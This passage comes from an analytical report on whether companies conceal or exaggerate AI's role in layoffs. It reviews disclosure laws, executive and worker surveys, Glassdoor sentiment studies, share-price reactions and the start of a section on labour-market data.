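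Another New York proposal would go further, giving workers displaced by AI 90 days of continued employment or pay, or a place in a retraining programme, and fining employers up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations, according to the Hunton lawyers. Such a law would help the workers, but it would also give employers a much stronger reason to deny that AI was involved. The state would then learn less from employers' answers, unless it also paid for inspectors.

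Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. Under the bill, companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the totals. Three House members introduced their own version in June 2026, and neither bill had become law by December, Giella reported. Hawley argued for the Senate bill by citing experts whose unemployment forecast matched the one Amodei had given in May 2025.

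### The risk of claiming too much

These rules all target employers who keep quiet about AI. Employers who exaggerate its role could instead violate US securities law, which forbids companies to mislead investors about facts that matter to them. David Shargel, a lawyer at Bracewell, told the human-resources association SHRM that companies "can face serious repercussions" if financial regulators think they have misled investors when explaining layoffs (republished in Bracewell, 2026). In the quoted remarks, he did not name any company that had been penalized for this.

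The risk depends on what the company claims. Anyone with access to the company's systems could check a claim like "AI now does the work of the 1,000 people we let go," but a forecast like "We expect AI to let us run with fewer people" is much harder to prove false. Legal caution may be one reason most companies that mentioned AI in early 2026 kept to budgets and forecasts. By the same reasoning, Oracle's admission that AI has already reduced its workforce deserves more weight than a remark on a conference stage.

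Shargel also thought that employees usually know how much their employer uses AI. If a company blames AI for layoffs and its staff have never seen AI affect their work, he said, "that can certainly lead to mistrust." Munster assumed that remaining employees get upset when a company attributes layoffs to AI, but on Shargel's account they can also get upset because the attribution is false.

People can also use a company's statements to investors to challenge its notices to a state, and vice versa. If an executive credits AI on an earnings call but the human resources department leaves New York's box blank, a shareholder can cite the notice to argue that the executive exaggerated, and a dismissed worker can cite the call to argue that the notice was false. The safest course is to be equally vague in both. SB 951 will make that harder for Californian companies that want credit for using AI.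 If they tell investors that software replaced their staff, they will have to either list the jobs and tasks in a public notice or explain why AI was not a substantial cause.

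## What executives and laid-off workers say in surveys

An executive who ticks New York's box or credits AI on an earnings call does so in the company's name. Survey researchers publish only totals, so executives have less reason to be guarded with them. If Munster is right, executives should report far more jobs lost to AI in surveys than companies have admitted in public.

Survey estimates of the share of companies that have cut jobs because of AI vary widely. They range from under 10% to about a third, with the most careful researchers finding the lowest shares. One survey reaches 60% by counting cuts in anticipation of AI, some of them only planned.

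### Executives surveyed by central banks

The largest of the careful surveys, reported in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), covers nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. It combines answers from panels run by three central banks and an Australian university, collected between November 2025 and January 2026, the month of Munster's post. The survey asked how "the adoption of artificial intelligence technologies" had affected the number of employees over the past three years, with five possible answers ranging from a rise of more than 5% to a fall of more than 5%.

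More than 90% of the executives reported no effect on employment. In the US, 89% reported none, and the rest were split so evenly between increases and decreases that the average effect was a 0.09% fall. That average is rough because the researchers counted every small change as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%. In a private workforce of about 135 million, it equals about 120,000 fewer jobs over three years. Challenger counted about 72,000 job cuts that employers publicly blamed on AI from 2023 to 2025.

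The two totals measure different things, because the executives' figure includes vacancies left unfilled and subtracts any jobs AI created. Even so, 120,000 jobs in three years is far too few for AI to have been the main reason for the 1.2 million cuts US employers announced in 2025 alone.

There are good reasons to trust these answers. In the US, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta check who the respondents are and do not pay them. The executives' past forecasts of their own companies' employment also tracked what happened a year later.

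But as with New York's checkbox, an executive could answer the question truthfully and still leave out cuts made in anticipation of AI or to pay for data centres. The US panel also gets only about 1,000 answers a month from companies of all sizes, so it can include few employers as large as Amazon.

The same executives expected AI to have a larger effect over the next three years. Across the four countries, 26% thought it would reduce their staff, while 63% still expected no effect. On average, they forecast a 0.7% fall in staff, or 1.2% in the US. The average British forecast went from a 0.8% fall in early 2025 to a 1.4% fall within a year. The researchers asked some of the British companies that expected a fall how it would happen. These companies expected about two-thirds of it to come from hiring fewer people.

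### Finance chiefs' plans for 2026

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) put similar questions to 734 financial executives near the end of 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Most of the answers came through a survey that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The executives estimated how much AI had changed total employment at their companies over the past year and how much it would change it over the next. The paper first appeared in March 2026, and the figures here are from the May revision.

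Large and small companies alike estimated that AI reduced their staff by only 0.01% in 2025. For 2026, companies with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their staff by 0.7%, while smaller ones expected a slight increase. In S&P Global's business survey, more small firms expected AI to add jobs than to cut them, though across all firms slightly more expected cuts. Small companies often use AI to take on work they could not have handled before, while large ones have more clerical staff to cut.

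Baslandze and colleagues weighted the answers to match the US economy and estimated that there would be about 502,000 fewer jobs in 2026, less than 0.4% of the workforce. The margin of error runs from 262,000 to 741,000. About three-quarters of the losses were expected in finance and in services that employ highly skilled people.

That is three and a half times the 142,393 AI-attributed cuts in the Challenger count for January to November 2026. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that companies are concealing cuts on a large scale, because they can also shrink by hiring fewer people. If reduced hiring accounted for two-thirds of the reduction, as the British executives expected, departures would account for about 167,000 jobs, which is close to the public count. This estimate is crude because it applies a British ratio to American companies, and the margin of error alone would allow anything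 from 87,000 to 247,000. Some concealment could fit within that range, but it isn't needed to explain the gap.

The researchers also asked the finance chiefs to say in their own words which roles AI would replace. Half wrote that it would replace none, 44% named some and 6% were unsure. Office and administrative jobs came up most often. Companies that named roles still expected only modest falls in total employment.

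Chief executives of large US companies were even more optimistic in a KPMG survey published in March. Only 9% planned to reduce their workforce in 2026 because of AI investments, and 55% expected to hire more as a direct result of AI, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). These answers are hard to reconcile with those of finance chiefs at large companies, who expected a net fall in employment. The finance chiefs' answers deserve more weight, because KPMG sells advice on AI and because the finance chiefs had to estimate a change in total employment, while a chief executive can say "more hiring" with a few AI specialists in mind.

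Companies' plans are a poor guide to what they later do. In mid-2025, 32% of respondents to McKinsey's yearly survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year. A year later, only 14% reported that it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. Yet the share expecting a reduction in the coming year rose to 39%. The 2026 survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

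If the finance chiefs overestimated AI's effect as badly, their private plans would amount to far fewer layoffs than companies publicly blamed on AI. That would suggest companies were exaggerating AI's role in layoffs rather than hiding it, but the comparison is loose because McKinsey counted organisations, not jobs.

Broad questions about the future produce even higher numbers. In a survey by the consultancy Mercer, 99% of executives expected AI to lead to at least some job losses within two years, according to Madhyamam's *99% of CEOs expect AI to cause job cuts within two years*. That figure would include executives who expected only one job to be lost.

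### Cuts made before the software is ready

Only one of these surveys separates job cuts made in anticipation of AI from those made after AI was in use. Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan questioned 1,006 top executives in 11 countries for the Return on AI Institute, an advisory firm they founded. Harvard Business Review published their account of what appears to be the same survey. The firm's press release, *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), reported that 2% of organisations had made large cuts tied to AI they were using, and that nearly 90% had reduced or frozen hiring because of what they expected AI to do later.

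The "thirty times" comes from dividing 60% by 2%. HRD's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* gives the 60% as the share of organisations that had cut jobs in anticipation of AI. But the passage it quotes from the full report refers to "actual or planned headcount reductions", so some of those cuts had not happened. The 60% also includes cuts of every size, whereas the 2% includes only large cuts due to AI already in use. A company that let ten people go because a chatbot now answered its phones would appear in neither figure. Both figures count organisations, so they don't show how many people lost their jobs for either reason.

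The 60% figure is also hard to believe for companies in general. Executives who cut staff in anticipation of AI must expect it to reduce the need for staff, but only 26% of executives in the central-bank surveys expected this in the next three years. The Return on AI Institute surveyed more countries and may have reached companies keener on AI, but the difference would have to be very large to explain the gap. The institute also advises companies on measuring the value of AI, and its main finding was that companies that measure it do better.

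The survey's findings on hiring are more credible because they match other findings. The British executives expected most of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people, and many managers in Resume.org's poll, described below, said AI had reduced their need for new staff. A company that freezes hiring avoids severance and can start hiring again if the software works less well than expected.

Some indirect evidence suggests that companies cut too early. Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue and found that 80% had reduced their workforce, but that the companies making cuts got no better return on their investment, as Angelo (2026) reported in Fortune. Companies could have cut before the tools were useful, or they could have cut for other reasons while trying out AI. Gartner also estimates that AI productivity directly caused less than 1%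 of layoffs in 2025, so it would be unwise to treat the 80% as AI-caused.

HRD also cites the outplacement firm Careerminds, which found that 35.6% of employers had rehired for more than half of the roles they had cut. Nearly a third had refilled between a quarter and a half of them. Some of these employers said their AI tools had needed more human oversight than they expected. Rehiring on that scale would mean many cuts had been premature, but Careerminds sells services to companies that lay people off, and Block rehired four people, far fewer than half of those it cut.

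Cuts made in anticipation of AI are therefore probably more common than large cuts made after AI was working, at least up to early 2026. If so, AI caused more cuts than its abilities at the time would suggest, which supports Munster's first claim, though how many more is unknown. A better survey would ask each company how many jobs it had cut, whether the AI tool was in use on the day of the cut, and who did the work six months later.

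### Managers who say they stress AI

The most direct evidence of AI washing comes from the careers site Resume.org, which polled 1,000 US hiring managers in December 2025. In *The Great Turnover*, 59% said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than admitting to financial constraints. Only 9% said AI had fully replaced certain roles, while 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires and another 45% reported little or no effect on staffing.

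If the 59% figure were accurate, most companies would find AI easier to talk about than money, the opposite of what Munster claims. But the statement combines whether a company stresses AI with why it does so, and a manager whose company talks about AI for honest reasons has no obvious way to agree with only the first part. Hiring managers may also know little about why the chief executive chose a particular explanation. "Stakeholders" could mean investors, customers or staff, and only staff are relevant to Munster's claim about morale.

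The 9% figure is just as uncertain. TechIntelPro reports on another Resume.org poll, of nearly 1,000 business leaders, which it dates to February 2026. In that poll, AI was the sole reason for eliminating roles at 21% of companies and the main reason at another 19%. HRTech Cube's *Survey* reports from the same poll that 29% of the leaders said AI-driven layoffs had already happened at their company. AI can't have advanced enough in the two months between the polls to explain the difference. Resume.org asked different people a different question, and "eliminated a role because of AI" is a looser test than "AI fully replaced the role". Managers in the first poll could also choose other reasons for layoffs, and *The Great Turnover* shows AI tied with reorganisation at 17% as the main reason for those planned in 2026. The second poll didn't offer those alternatives.

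### What laid-off workers say

Workers can describe what their employer told them, but few can see why it decided to cut jobs. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees from 4 to 19 February 2026. In the same quarter, Gallup asked people who were out of work because of a layoff to give the primary reason for it in their own words. Only 1% mentioned AI or automation, according to James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*. The most common reasons were restructuring (15%) and budgets and cost-cutting (11%), according to HRD's *Workers who skip AI tools are paying for it with their jobs*.

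The result surprised Jim Harter, Gallup's chief workplace scientist. "They didn't just blame AI," he told reporters, as quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*.

The 1% figure is less surprising when compared with the number of people who lose their jobs in an ordinary month. James and Pendell cite 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026, or nearly 23 million a year at that rate. Employers publicly blamed AI for about 55,000 cuts in 2025, roughly one in 400 of a total that size, so 1% is higher than the public announcements would suggest. But the figure is based on very few people. Bloomberg's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026) reports 660 unemployed respondents, and 1% of all 660 would be about seven.

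James and Pendell warn that 1% may understate AI's indirect role, since a worker who was told about "restructuring" can't know whether AI was the reason. They also found that technology workers who used AI less than once a month were three times as likely to have been laid off as those who used it more often. AI could therefore affect whom a company lays off without changing how many. The link may also have nothing to do with AI skills, if companies were cutting jobs in which people had little use for AI.

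Five months later, Resume Genius, which sells a CV builder, got a very different answer. On 29 July it used the online polling company Pollfish to survey 1,000 US workers who said they had lost a job in the past two years to downsizing, restructuring or budget cuts. In its *2026 AI Layoffs Report* (2026), 22% said their employer had told them directly that automation had replaced them, 31% suspected AI without confirmation, and 47% did not believe AI had played a role. Among former technology workers, 39% said their employer had told them.

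Much of the difference comes from the wording. Gallup asked for one main reason and suggested none, so respondents had to think of AI before any other reason. Resume Genius asked specifically about AI, and respondents who thought it was a minor factor could still choose one of the two answers blaming it. Between the two surveys, AI had also become the most common reason given in job-cut announcements.

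Even so, 22% is too high to be a plausible national figure. Suppose only a quarter of the 1.9 million people who lose their jobs each month meet Resume Genius' definition of a layoff. At that rate, more than 100,000 people a month would be hearing from their employers that automation had replaced them. The Challenger count for AI peaked at 38,579 cuts in a month. Small employers make many cuts that never reach the news, but it is hard to imagine that they were replacing people with AI several times as often as large companies were.

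INTOO, which helps laid-off workers find jobs, commissioned a Harris Poll survey of employed Americans. O'Bannon (2026), in *69% of Employees Think ‘AI Layoffs’ Are Just an Excuse*, reported that 69% agreed that AI layoffs are just an excuse and that the real motive is cutting costs. INTOO's *19 Fascinating Stats on Layoff Anxiety* words the same finding as "often an excuse", a much weaker claim, since someone could agree with it and still think a third of AI layoffs are real. People also tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, so a neutral question would probably have produced a lower figure.

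In the Resume Genius poll, nearly a third of laid-off workers suspected that AI had contributed to their layoff, though no one had confirmed it to them. Most of the employees in the INTOO poll suspected employers of falsely blaming AI for layoffs, but that poll measured only suspicion, not what companies did. Many workers evidently distrust the official explanation whether or not employers cite AI.

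### How much weight each survey deserves

The biggest difference in quality between the surveys is how researchers recruited respondents. Yotzov and colleagues cite research showing that as many as 80% of respondents to a paid online survey of a specialised group can be impostors who, for example, claim to be executives to qualify. The Atlanta Fed recruits executives by telephone and confirms their jobs, and Gallup recruits its panel at random. Resume Genius describes no check that its respondents had been laid off, and polls of "hiring managers" or "business leaders" also risk including impostors.

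Chief Executive's *C-Suite Survey Finds AI Already Cutting Jobs At One-Third Of Companies* found that 31% of companies had already reduced headcount because of AI. Larger companies expect deeper cuts, but company size matters less than this might suggest. Yotzov and colleagues gave larger employers more weight in three of their four countries, and about nine in ten executives still reported no effect.

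| Weight | Survey | Respondents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives, four countries | May miss anticipatory cuts |
| High | Baslandze and colleagues | 734 US finance executives | Figures for 2026 are plans |
| High for what workers were told, low for the true cause | James and Pendell | Laid-off US workers | Workers may not know the reason |
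| Medium | McKinsey | 1,719 people, 97 countries | Counts organisations, not jobs |
| Low to medium | KPMG, via Axios | Chief executives of large US companies | Plans only, and the sponsor sells AI advice |
| Low | Return on AI Institute | 1,006 executives, 11 countries | Compares cuts of all sizes with large ones |
| Low | Resume Genius | 1,000 laid-off US workers | Prompted question, online panel |
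| Low | *The Great Turnover* | 1,000 US hiring managers | Asks about an action and its motive at once |
| Very low | INTOO | Employed Americans | Measures opinion about other people's layoffs |

### Reluctance in public, candour in private?

The better surveys count against Munster's claim that executives were hiding AI's role in leaner companies. When he made it, executives who could answer without being named were reporting almost no jobs lost to AI, so most of them seem to have had nothing to hide. A few dozen very large companies like Amazon, the sort Munster had in mind, could still have been concealing a great deal, because so few companies would barely affect the results of these surveys.

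One result supports a milder version of his claim. In December 2025, Yotzov and colleagues asked about 3,000 US workers the same questions. The workers expected AI to increase employment at their companies by 0.5% over three years, while US executives expected a fall of 1.2%. The gap should have been smaller if executives had been frank with their staff about what they expected. But workers may also have heard the warnings and thought them overblown, as Amazon's staff could have done with Jassy's memo. If executives were holding anything back in early 2026, it was more likely a forecast of future cuts than the cause of past ones.

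Executives might also be guarded with a central bank that knows who they are. Researchers could avoid this problem with a list experiment, which wouldn't require any executive to admit that AI played a part. They would show half the executives four possible reasons for recent job cuts and the other half the same four plus AI, and ask only how many applied. If the second group's average was 0.2 higher, AI would have played a part at about 20% of the companies. If the figure was much lower when researchers asked the same executives directly, that would be good evidence of the reluctance Munster described.

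## How staff and investors react when AI is named

An executive who announces layoffs addresses investors, customers, public officials and the remaining staff at once, and an explanation that pleases investors may frighten staff. Munster's claim and the charge of AI washing both depend on how these audiences react.

Munster argues that executives should keep quiet about AI even when it caused the cuts, because employees who hear that AI made their colleagues unnecessary may conclude that they are next.

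The AI-washing argument predicts the opposite reaction from investors, because "AI has made us more efficient" presents a job cut as progress, whereas "We hired too many people" admits a mistake. According to *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026), companies that tie their cuts to an AI strategy signal to financial markets that they are restructuring before they have to. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, adds that managers who have spent heavily on AI have to show a return, and that cutting the payroll is a quick way to produce one.

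Customers matter most to companies that sell AI. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that AI companies' alarming warnings work as marketing, because a technology that can destroy civilisation must be powerful. A layoff credited to AI could advertise a company's software in the same way. But naming AI can also bring letters from senators and questions from officials about a state layoff notice, which gives executives a reason to keep quiet.

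| | Munster's argument | The AI-washing argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Morale of remaining staff** | Falls further when the employer names AI than when it gives another reason | Any extra fall is small enough for executives to accept |
| **Share price** | Any gain from naming AI is too small to make up for the harm to morale | Rises more, or falls less, when the employer names AI |
| **Choice of audience** | Executives leave AI out, above all when they address staff | Executives mention AI, above all when they address investors |

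Under both arguments, executives should talk more about AI to investors than to staff, so their choice of audience is a poor test of which argument is right. Amazon did the opposite in 2025. A better test would compare morale and share prices after layoffs blamed on AI with those after similar layoffs explained in other ways. Both arguments could also be right about how staff and investors react, in which case executives who care more about their staff will keep quiet about AI, while those who care more about the share price will discuss it.

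### The Pittsburgh study

Mark Ma, a professor of business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, worked with Yuye Ding, Jun Wu and Yucheng Yang to study staff and investors. Their working paper, *Tracking Artificial Intelligence Sentiment in the US Labor Market*, dates from April 2026. Luccioni and LaCroix cite it, and Ma described the research in an article that August.

The team used millions of reviews from Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers. It also used about 10,000 earnings call transcripts, thousands of financial reports, and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs that US public companies made over five years. The team's online tracker of attitudes to AI covers more than 3,200 firms, according to the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*.

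The researchers found that comments about AI in the Glassdoor reviews were much more negative than the reviews as a whole. Comments about job security were the most critical by far. Employees also complained of poor training, few chances to improve their skills and weak leadership on AI, and some doubted that the tools made anyone more productive. When a company announced layoffs due to AI, the researchers found "a sharp decline" in the tone of these comments. In the article, Ma gives no figure for the decline, so it is hard to compare with the effect of ordinary layoffs.

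Managers were willing to discuss AI with investors and were consistently optimistic about it on the earnings calls. But praising a technology is easier than telling staff that their colleagues lost their jobs because of it.

Investors barely reacted to the layoffs. The average share-price return was close to zero, and returns were negative or close to zero for more than half of the announcements.

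These results fit neither argument completely. Layoffs blamed on AI upset staff, as Munster assumed. The AI-washing argument depends on investors rewarding such layoffs, and they did not do so reliably. An executive who knew both results would have good reason to avoid mentioning AI. Yet employers often blamed AI in 2026, so many executives expected a better reaction, were willing to accept a bad one, or were telling the truth.

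Ma also found that announcements of AI-related job cuts and of AI investment rose together, and he thinks this is because companies are deliberately shrinking their workforces as a strategy. Some companies made the cuts first, to free up money for AI. Those cases are good evidence of a link, but the general correlation is weaker evidence because companies talked more about AI overall during those five years, so both kinds of announcement would probably have become more common anyway.

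Ma's most ambitious conclusion is that employees' fear cancels out the productivity gains companies expect from AI. Firms whose staff felt better about AI were more productive, while managers' optimism was not significantly related to productivity. He told Miami Herald readers that negative sentiment among employees "is hurting productivity". But software that works badly could explain both the low productivity and the negative sentiment. If Ma is right, executives have a financial reason to protect morale, which makes Munster's account of their motive more plausible.

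### The layoff and the explanation

Layoffs upset the people who stay, whatever reason the employer gives. *Layoffs Cast a Long Shadow* (Martin, 2025), a Glassdoor study of mass layoffs since the pandemic, found that employees who kept their jobs rated their employers 0.16 stars lower, out of five, over the following two years. Faisal Hoque's *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* cites a survey of 5,400 US employees in which engagement was 44% at organisations that had laid people off for any reason, compared with 51% overall. In the same survey, 58% of the employees who were not laid off became more likely to look for another job.

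Munster's claim concerns only the additional harm done by naming AI:

*Effect of naming AI = change in morale after layoffs blamed on AI − change in morale after similar layoffs explained in another way*

Ma reports how remaining staff changed their ratings after layoffs the employer blamed on AI, but not after layoffs it explained another way, so his result could reflect mainly the layoffs themselves. If ratings fell by 0.25 stars when the employer blamed AI and by 0.16 stars when it gave another reason, naming AI would account for 0.09 stars. The other 0.16 would come from the layoff itself, and the employer could not avoid it by staying silent about AI.

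The comparison would also need layoffs that cut a similar share of staff. Block blamed AI when it cut about 40% of its workforce, and a cut that large would have frightened the remaining employees even if Jack Dorsey had never mentioned AI.

Ma's measure is also hard to interpret because it tracks what employees write about AI, not their general morale. An employee whose colleagues were laid off in a "restructuring" may complain about management. If the employer had blamed AI, the same employee might have complained about AI instead, without being any unhappier. Only the complaint about AI would lower the measure.

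Ma told Miami Herald readers that employees are "still satisfied with the firm" but "really not happy with the AI adoption". The recruitment company 4 Corner Resources reports that Glassdoor similarly found no statistically significant fall in overall satisfaction among workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. But many of those workers have employers that have made no layoffs, so the result could hide a fall in morale at the companies that have.

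Other explanations can hurt morale too. *The Majority of Employees See 'AI Layoffs' As an Excuse* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2026) reports that 76% of employees in INTOO's Harris Poll thought better management could have avoided most recent layoffs. Admitting to overhiring confirms their suspicion, while blaming AI shifts some responsibility from management to technology. Naming AI might therefore make staff less angry with their bosses, even if it makes them more afraid for their jobs. Of these two effects, Munster considers only the fear.

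In a controlled experiment, researchers could describe the same layoff to several thousand employees, with identical job losses and severance pay, and randomly vary only the reason given. One group would read that AI had taken over the work, another that the company had hired too many people, and a third that sales had fallen. A fourth would get no reason. The researchers would then ask everyone how secure they would feel in their job, how much they would trust management, and whether they would look for work elsewhere.

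If the AI group felt less safe than the others but trusted management just as much, Munster would be right about fear but wrong to treat fear as the whole of morale. People imagining a layoff may react differently from people living through one, but the groups would differ only in the stated reason for the layoff, and Ma's results lack that comparison.

### Complaints about AI on Glassdoor

Employees' comments about AI have become more negative as well as more common. Glassdoor's August 2026 report, which Martin also wrote, found that mentions of AI in reviews rose by 240% between May 2025 and May 2026. HRD's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative* reports that 81% of reviews that mentioned AI were positive about it in 2019, but only 43% were in 2026, when 53% of the comments were negative.

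The comparison with 2019 is rough because office workers had no chatbots then, and those who mentioned AI in a review were probably more likely to be building it than to have it imposed on them.

Fear of replacement was the most common complaint, but it made up only 20% of the negative comments, or about 11% of all comments about AI. Another 14% of the critics objected to being forced to use AI tools, and 13% thought AI was distracting the company from its main business. Employees do have the fear Munster describes, but most of their complaints about AI have little to do with how their employer explains a layoff.

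A quarter of the reviews that listed AI as a drawback of the job also mentioned layoffs. This doesn't show that the employers had blamed AI for the layoffs. Reviewers may have connected the two themselves or listed them as separate grievances. Comparing these reviews with the wording of each company's announcement would help distinguish these possibilities.

Glassdoor also found that employees who wrote positively about AI were 47% less likely to apply for other jobs in the month after their review, according to HRD. But people who like their jobs tend to apply elsewhere less and may also review their employer's software more favorably, so the figure probably overstates what a company would gain by improving employees' opinions of AI.

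Opinions also varied greatly by occupation. Company leaders and sales managers were among the most positive about AI, while 98% of the comments from insurance claims adjusters were negative. An executive who has experienced AI mainly as an opportunity may therefore misjudge how staff will react to hearing that it is the reason for job cuts.

### Exaggeration and trust

Employees seem to dislike AI most when their leaders promise more than they deliver. The AI-Driven Enterprise (AIDE) Institute, a research group that tracks companies' use of AI, looked at Glassdoor reviews of S&P 500 companies from January 2024 to June 2026 and compared them with its own ratings of how far each company's talk about AI matched its actual use. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* reports the results:

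| Company's approach to AI | Negative share of reviews about AI |
|---|---|
| Leaders' talk outpaced implementation | 27.5% |
| Talk and implementation were both strong | 12.6% |
| Implementation came before talk | 7.2% |

If these differences carry over to layoffs, falsely blaming AI would hurt morale more than accurately blaming it. AI washing would then harm a company's relations with its staff, as the lawyer David Shargel warned, and an honest executive at a company with working AI tools would have less to fear than Munster supposes.

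AIDE did not study explanations for layoffs, though. It examined more than 500,000 reviews, according to HR Dive, but only 4,278 discussed AI, and the people who wrote those may not be typical of their colleagues. The institute also warns that it found associations, not causes, and its ratings of companies' talk and implementation involve judgement.

Employees' opinions of AI were closely tied to their opinions of senior leaders. Those who wrote negatively about AI rated their leaders 2.04 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.34 among those who wrote positively. That gap was wider than the gaps for pay, culture or work-life balance. Leaders may lose trust by handling AI badly, but employees who already distrust their leaders are also likely to dislike whatever those leaders introduce. If the distrust came first, an executive's choice of words during a layoff would matter less than their existing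 reputation.

### Share prices

Researchers usually measure investors' response with an **event study**, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return expected from the market's movement. For example, a share might normally move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. If the market rises 1% on the day the company announces layoffs and the share rises 3%, the unexplained part is 1.8 percentage points. An event study averages that figure across many companies.

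Ma found an average share-price reaction of close to zero, but names Block as an exception because its shares jumped after it said it was cutting staff due to AI. The jump is poor evidence that investors reward companies for mentioning AI. Dorsey announced the cuts in a letter that also reported fast profit growth and forecast more, and investors could have been reacting to that. They may also have welcomed the savings from cutting 4,000 employees, which would have been just as large if Dorsey had blamed overhiring.

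A few cases like Block can also make an average misleading. If 99 companies' shares each fell by 0.2% and one company's jumped by 20%, the average return would be almost zero. Executives who remember the one success could think that naming AI works, even though shares fell slightly at the other 99 companies.

Goldman Sachs found a worse reaction than Ma did. The bank compared layoff announcements with companies' earnings-season comments and later share performance. Shares fell by about 2% on average after layoffs that companies attributed to automation or restructuring, according to Particle.news' *Goldman Sachs Finds 'AI' Layoff Announcements Now Drive Stock Declines*. Despite the headline, the falls were steeper when companies cited restructuring.

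This difference is consistent with a weaker version of the AI-washing argument. If shares fall less when a company cites automation than when it cites restructuring, an executive announcing cuts benefits from citing automation, even though the price falls either way.

But the companies that cited restructuring may already have been in worse financial shape. Goldman found that companies announcing layoffs had weaker profit growth than others in their industry and faster growth in capital spending, debt and interest costs. Investors could have been reacting to those finances rather than to the stated reason for the layoffs. Goldman's −2% and Ma's zero also come from different sets of announcements, so the two-point difference between them doesn't measure the effect of naming AI.

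Investors may react little to an official announcement because they have already heard the news, not because they are indifferent. Reuters reported Amazon's second round of cuts before the company confirmed it, so a study that measured the share price only around the official announcement would miss any response to the leak.

Ma suggests that investors reacted so little because layoffs have hidden harms, and that employees' fear is one of the largest. For this to be the reason, investors would have to foresee a slow loss of productivity when they hear of the cuts. They could simply have doubted that the cuts would help. Ma himself cites an Atlanta Fed study in which about 90% of executives believed that AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies, and Gartner's survey, as Angelo reported, found no better returns at companies that had cut staff. An investor who knew this would have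 little reason to pay more for a company because it had replaced people with software.

AI washing can persist even if investors don't reward it, because executives act on the reaction they expect. Many people expected share prices to rise. Mukunda (2025), in *Why AI-Fueled Layoffs Will Backfire*, argued against AI-driven layoffs but mentioned the "post-layoff stock bump" in passing, as though it were common knowledge. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* likewise treats positive share-price reactions as frequent. Executives who believed this would have blamed AI for ordinary layoffs and been disappointed. They might then stop, so the share of cuts blamed on AI could fall without any change in AI's effect on jobs.

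### Whether silence protects morale

Silence about AI's role in job cuts can protect morale only if it keeps staff from thinking that AI was responsible, and many already worry about AI before their employer says anything. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average US worker estimated a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. People who did not use AI at work were as worried as those who did.

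Taken literally, that would mean 27 million of about 135 million private-sector workers losing their jobs, more than 100 times the number of cuts that employers publicly blamed on AI in 2025 and the first 11 months of 2026. People answer questions about probabilities loosely, so the figure is better evidence of widespread worry than of how many jobs will be lost. Even so, employers' announcements alone could not have produced this much fear.

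Wei Cai, who teaches accounting at Columbia Business School, found similar worries at companies whose work is highly exposed to generative AI. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, these companies hired less, their employees became more concerned about job security, and ratings of their chief executives fell. Staff seem to have reacted to the technology, or to the slowdown in hiring, well before layoffs blamed on AI became common. Cai recommends that leaders explain openly how jobs will change, the opposite of the silence Munster describes.

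Still, very few of the laid-off workers in Gallup's survey blamed AI, and even when Resume Genius asked about it directly, nearly half did not believe it had played a role. Staying silent about AI could therefore spare some employees a new worry, while those who already suspected it might be relieved to get a straight answer.

Both surveys questioned people who had left, but Munster's claim is about those who stayed. Remaining staff can see more, because they find out who or what takes over the work. If a chatbot starts answering the calls that a dismissed colleague used to take, leaving AI out of the announcement won't hide the reason from the rest of that team, though it may hide it from employees in other departments, who don't see the change directly.

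Executives who leave AI out of a layoff message have usually talked about it elsewhere. The managers in Ma's transcripts repeatedly praised AI on calls that their employees could listen to or read about. Sarah Smith, who runs internal communications at Yahoo, told Axios that employees hear such claims too and are "the first people who can fact-check the corporate AI story". If a company tells investors every quarter how much work AI is saving but doesn't mention AI when it explains a layoff, employees are left to infer the connection.

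## What labour data show about AI and job losses

Official surveys of households and payrolls can test Munster's first claim without relying on what employers say about AI. US figures up to November 2026 show no general loss of jobs to AI, but they show weaker hiring of young people in the occupations where AI is most useful, which could be an early effect of AI.

National figures are relevant to the broad reading of his claim, that AI is making companies in general leaner, but they show little about Amazon alone. The date of each finding also matters, because AI systems improved greatly during 2026 and a study published in January describes the labour market of 2025.

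### Comparing exposed and unexposed jobs

Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) lists natural disasters, economic disruptions and seasonal trends among the many reasons unemployment rises and falls. Economists therefore rank occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or already does, and compare the most exposed workers with the least exposed. If AI is causing job losses, the most exposed workers should be doing worse.

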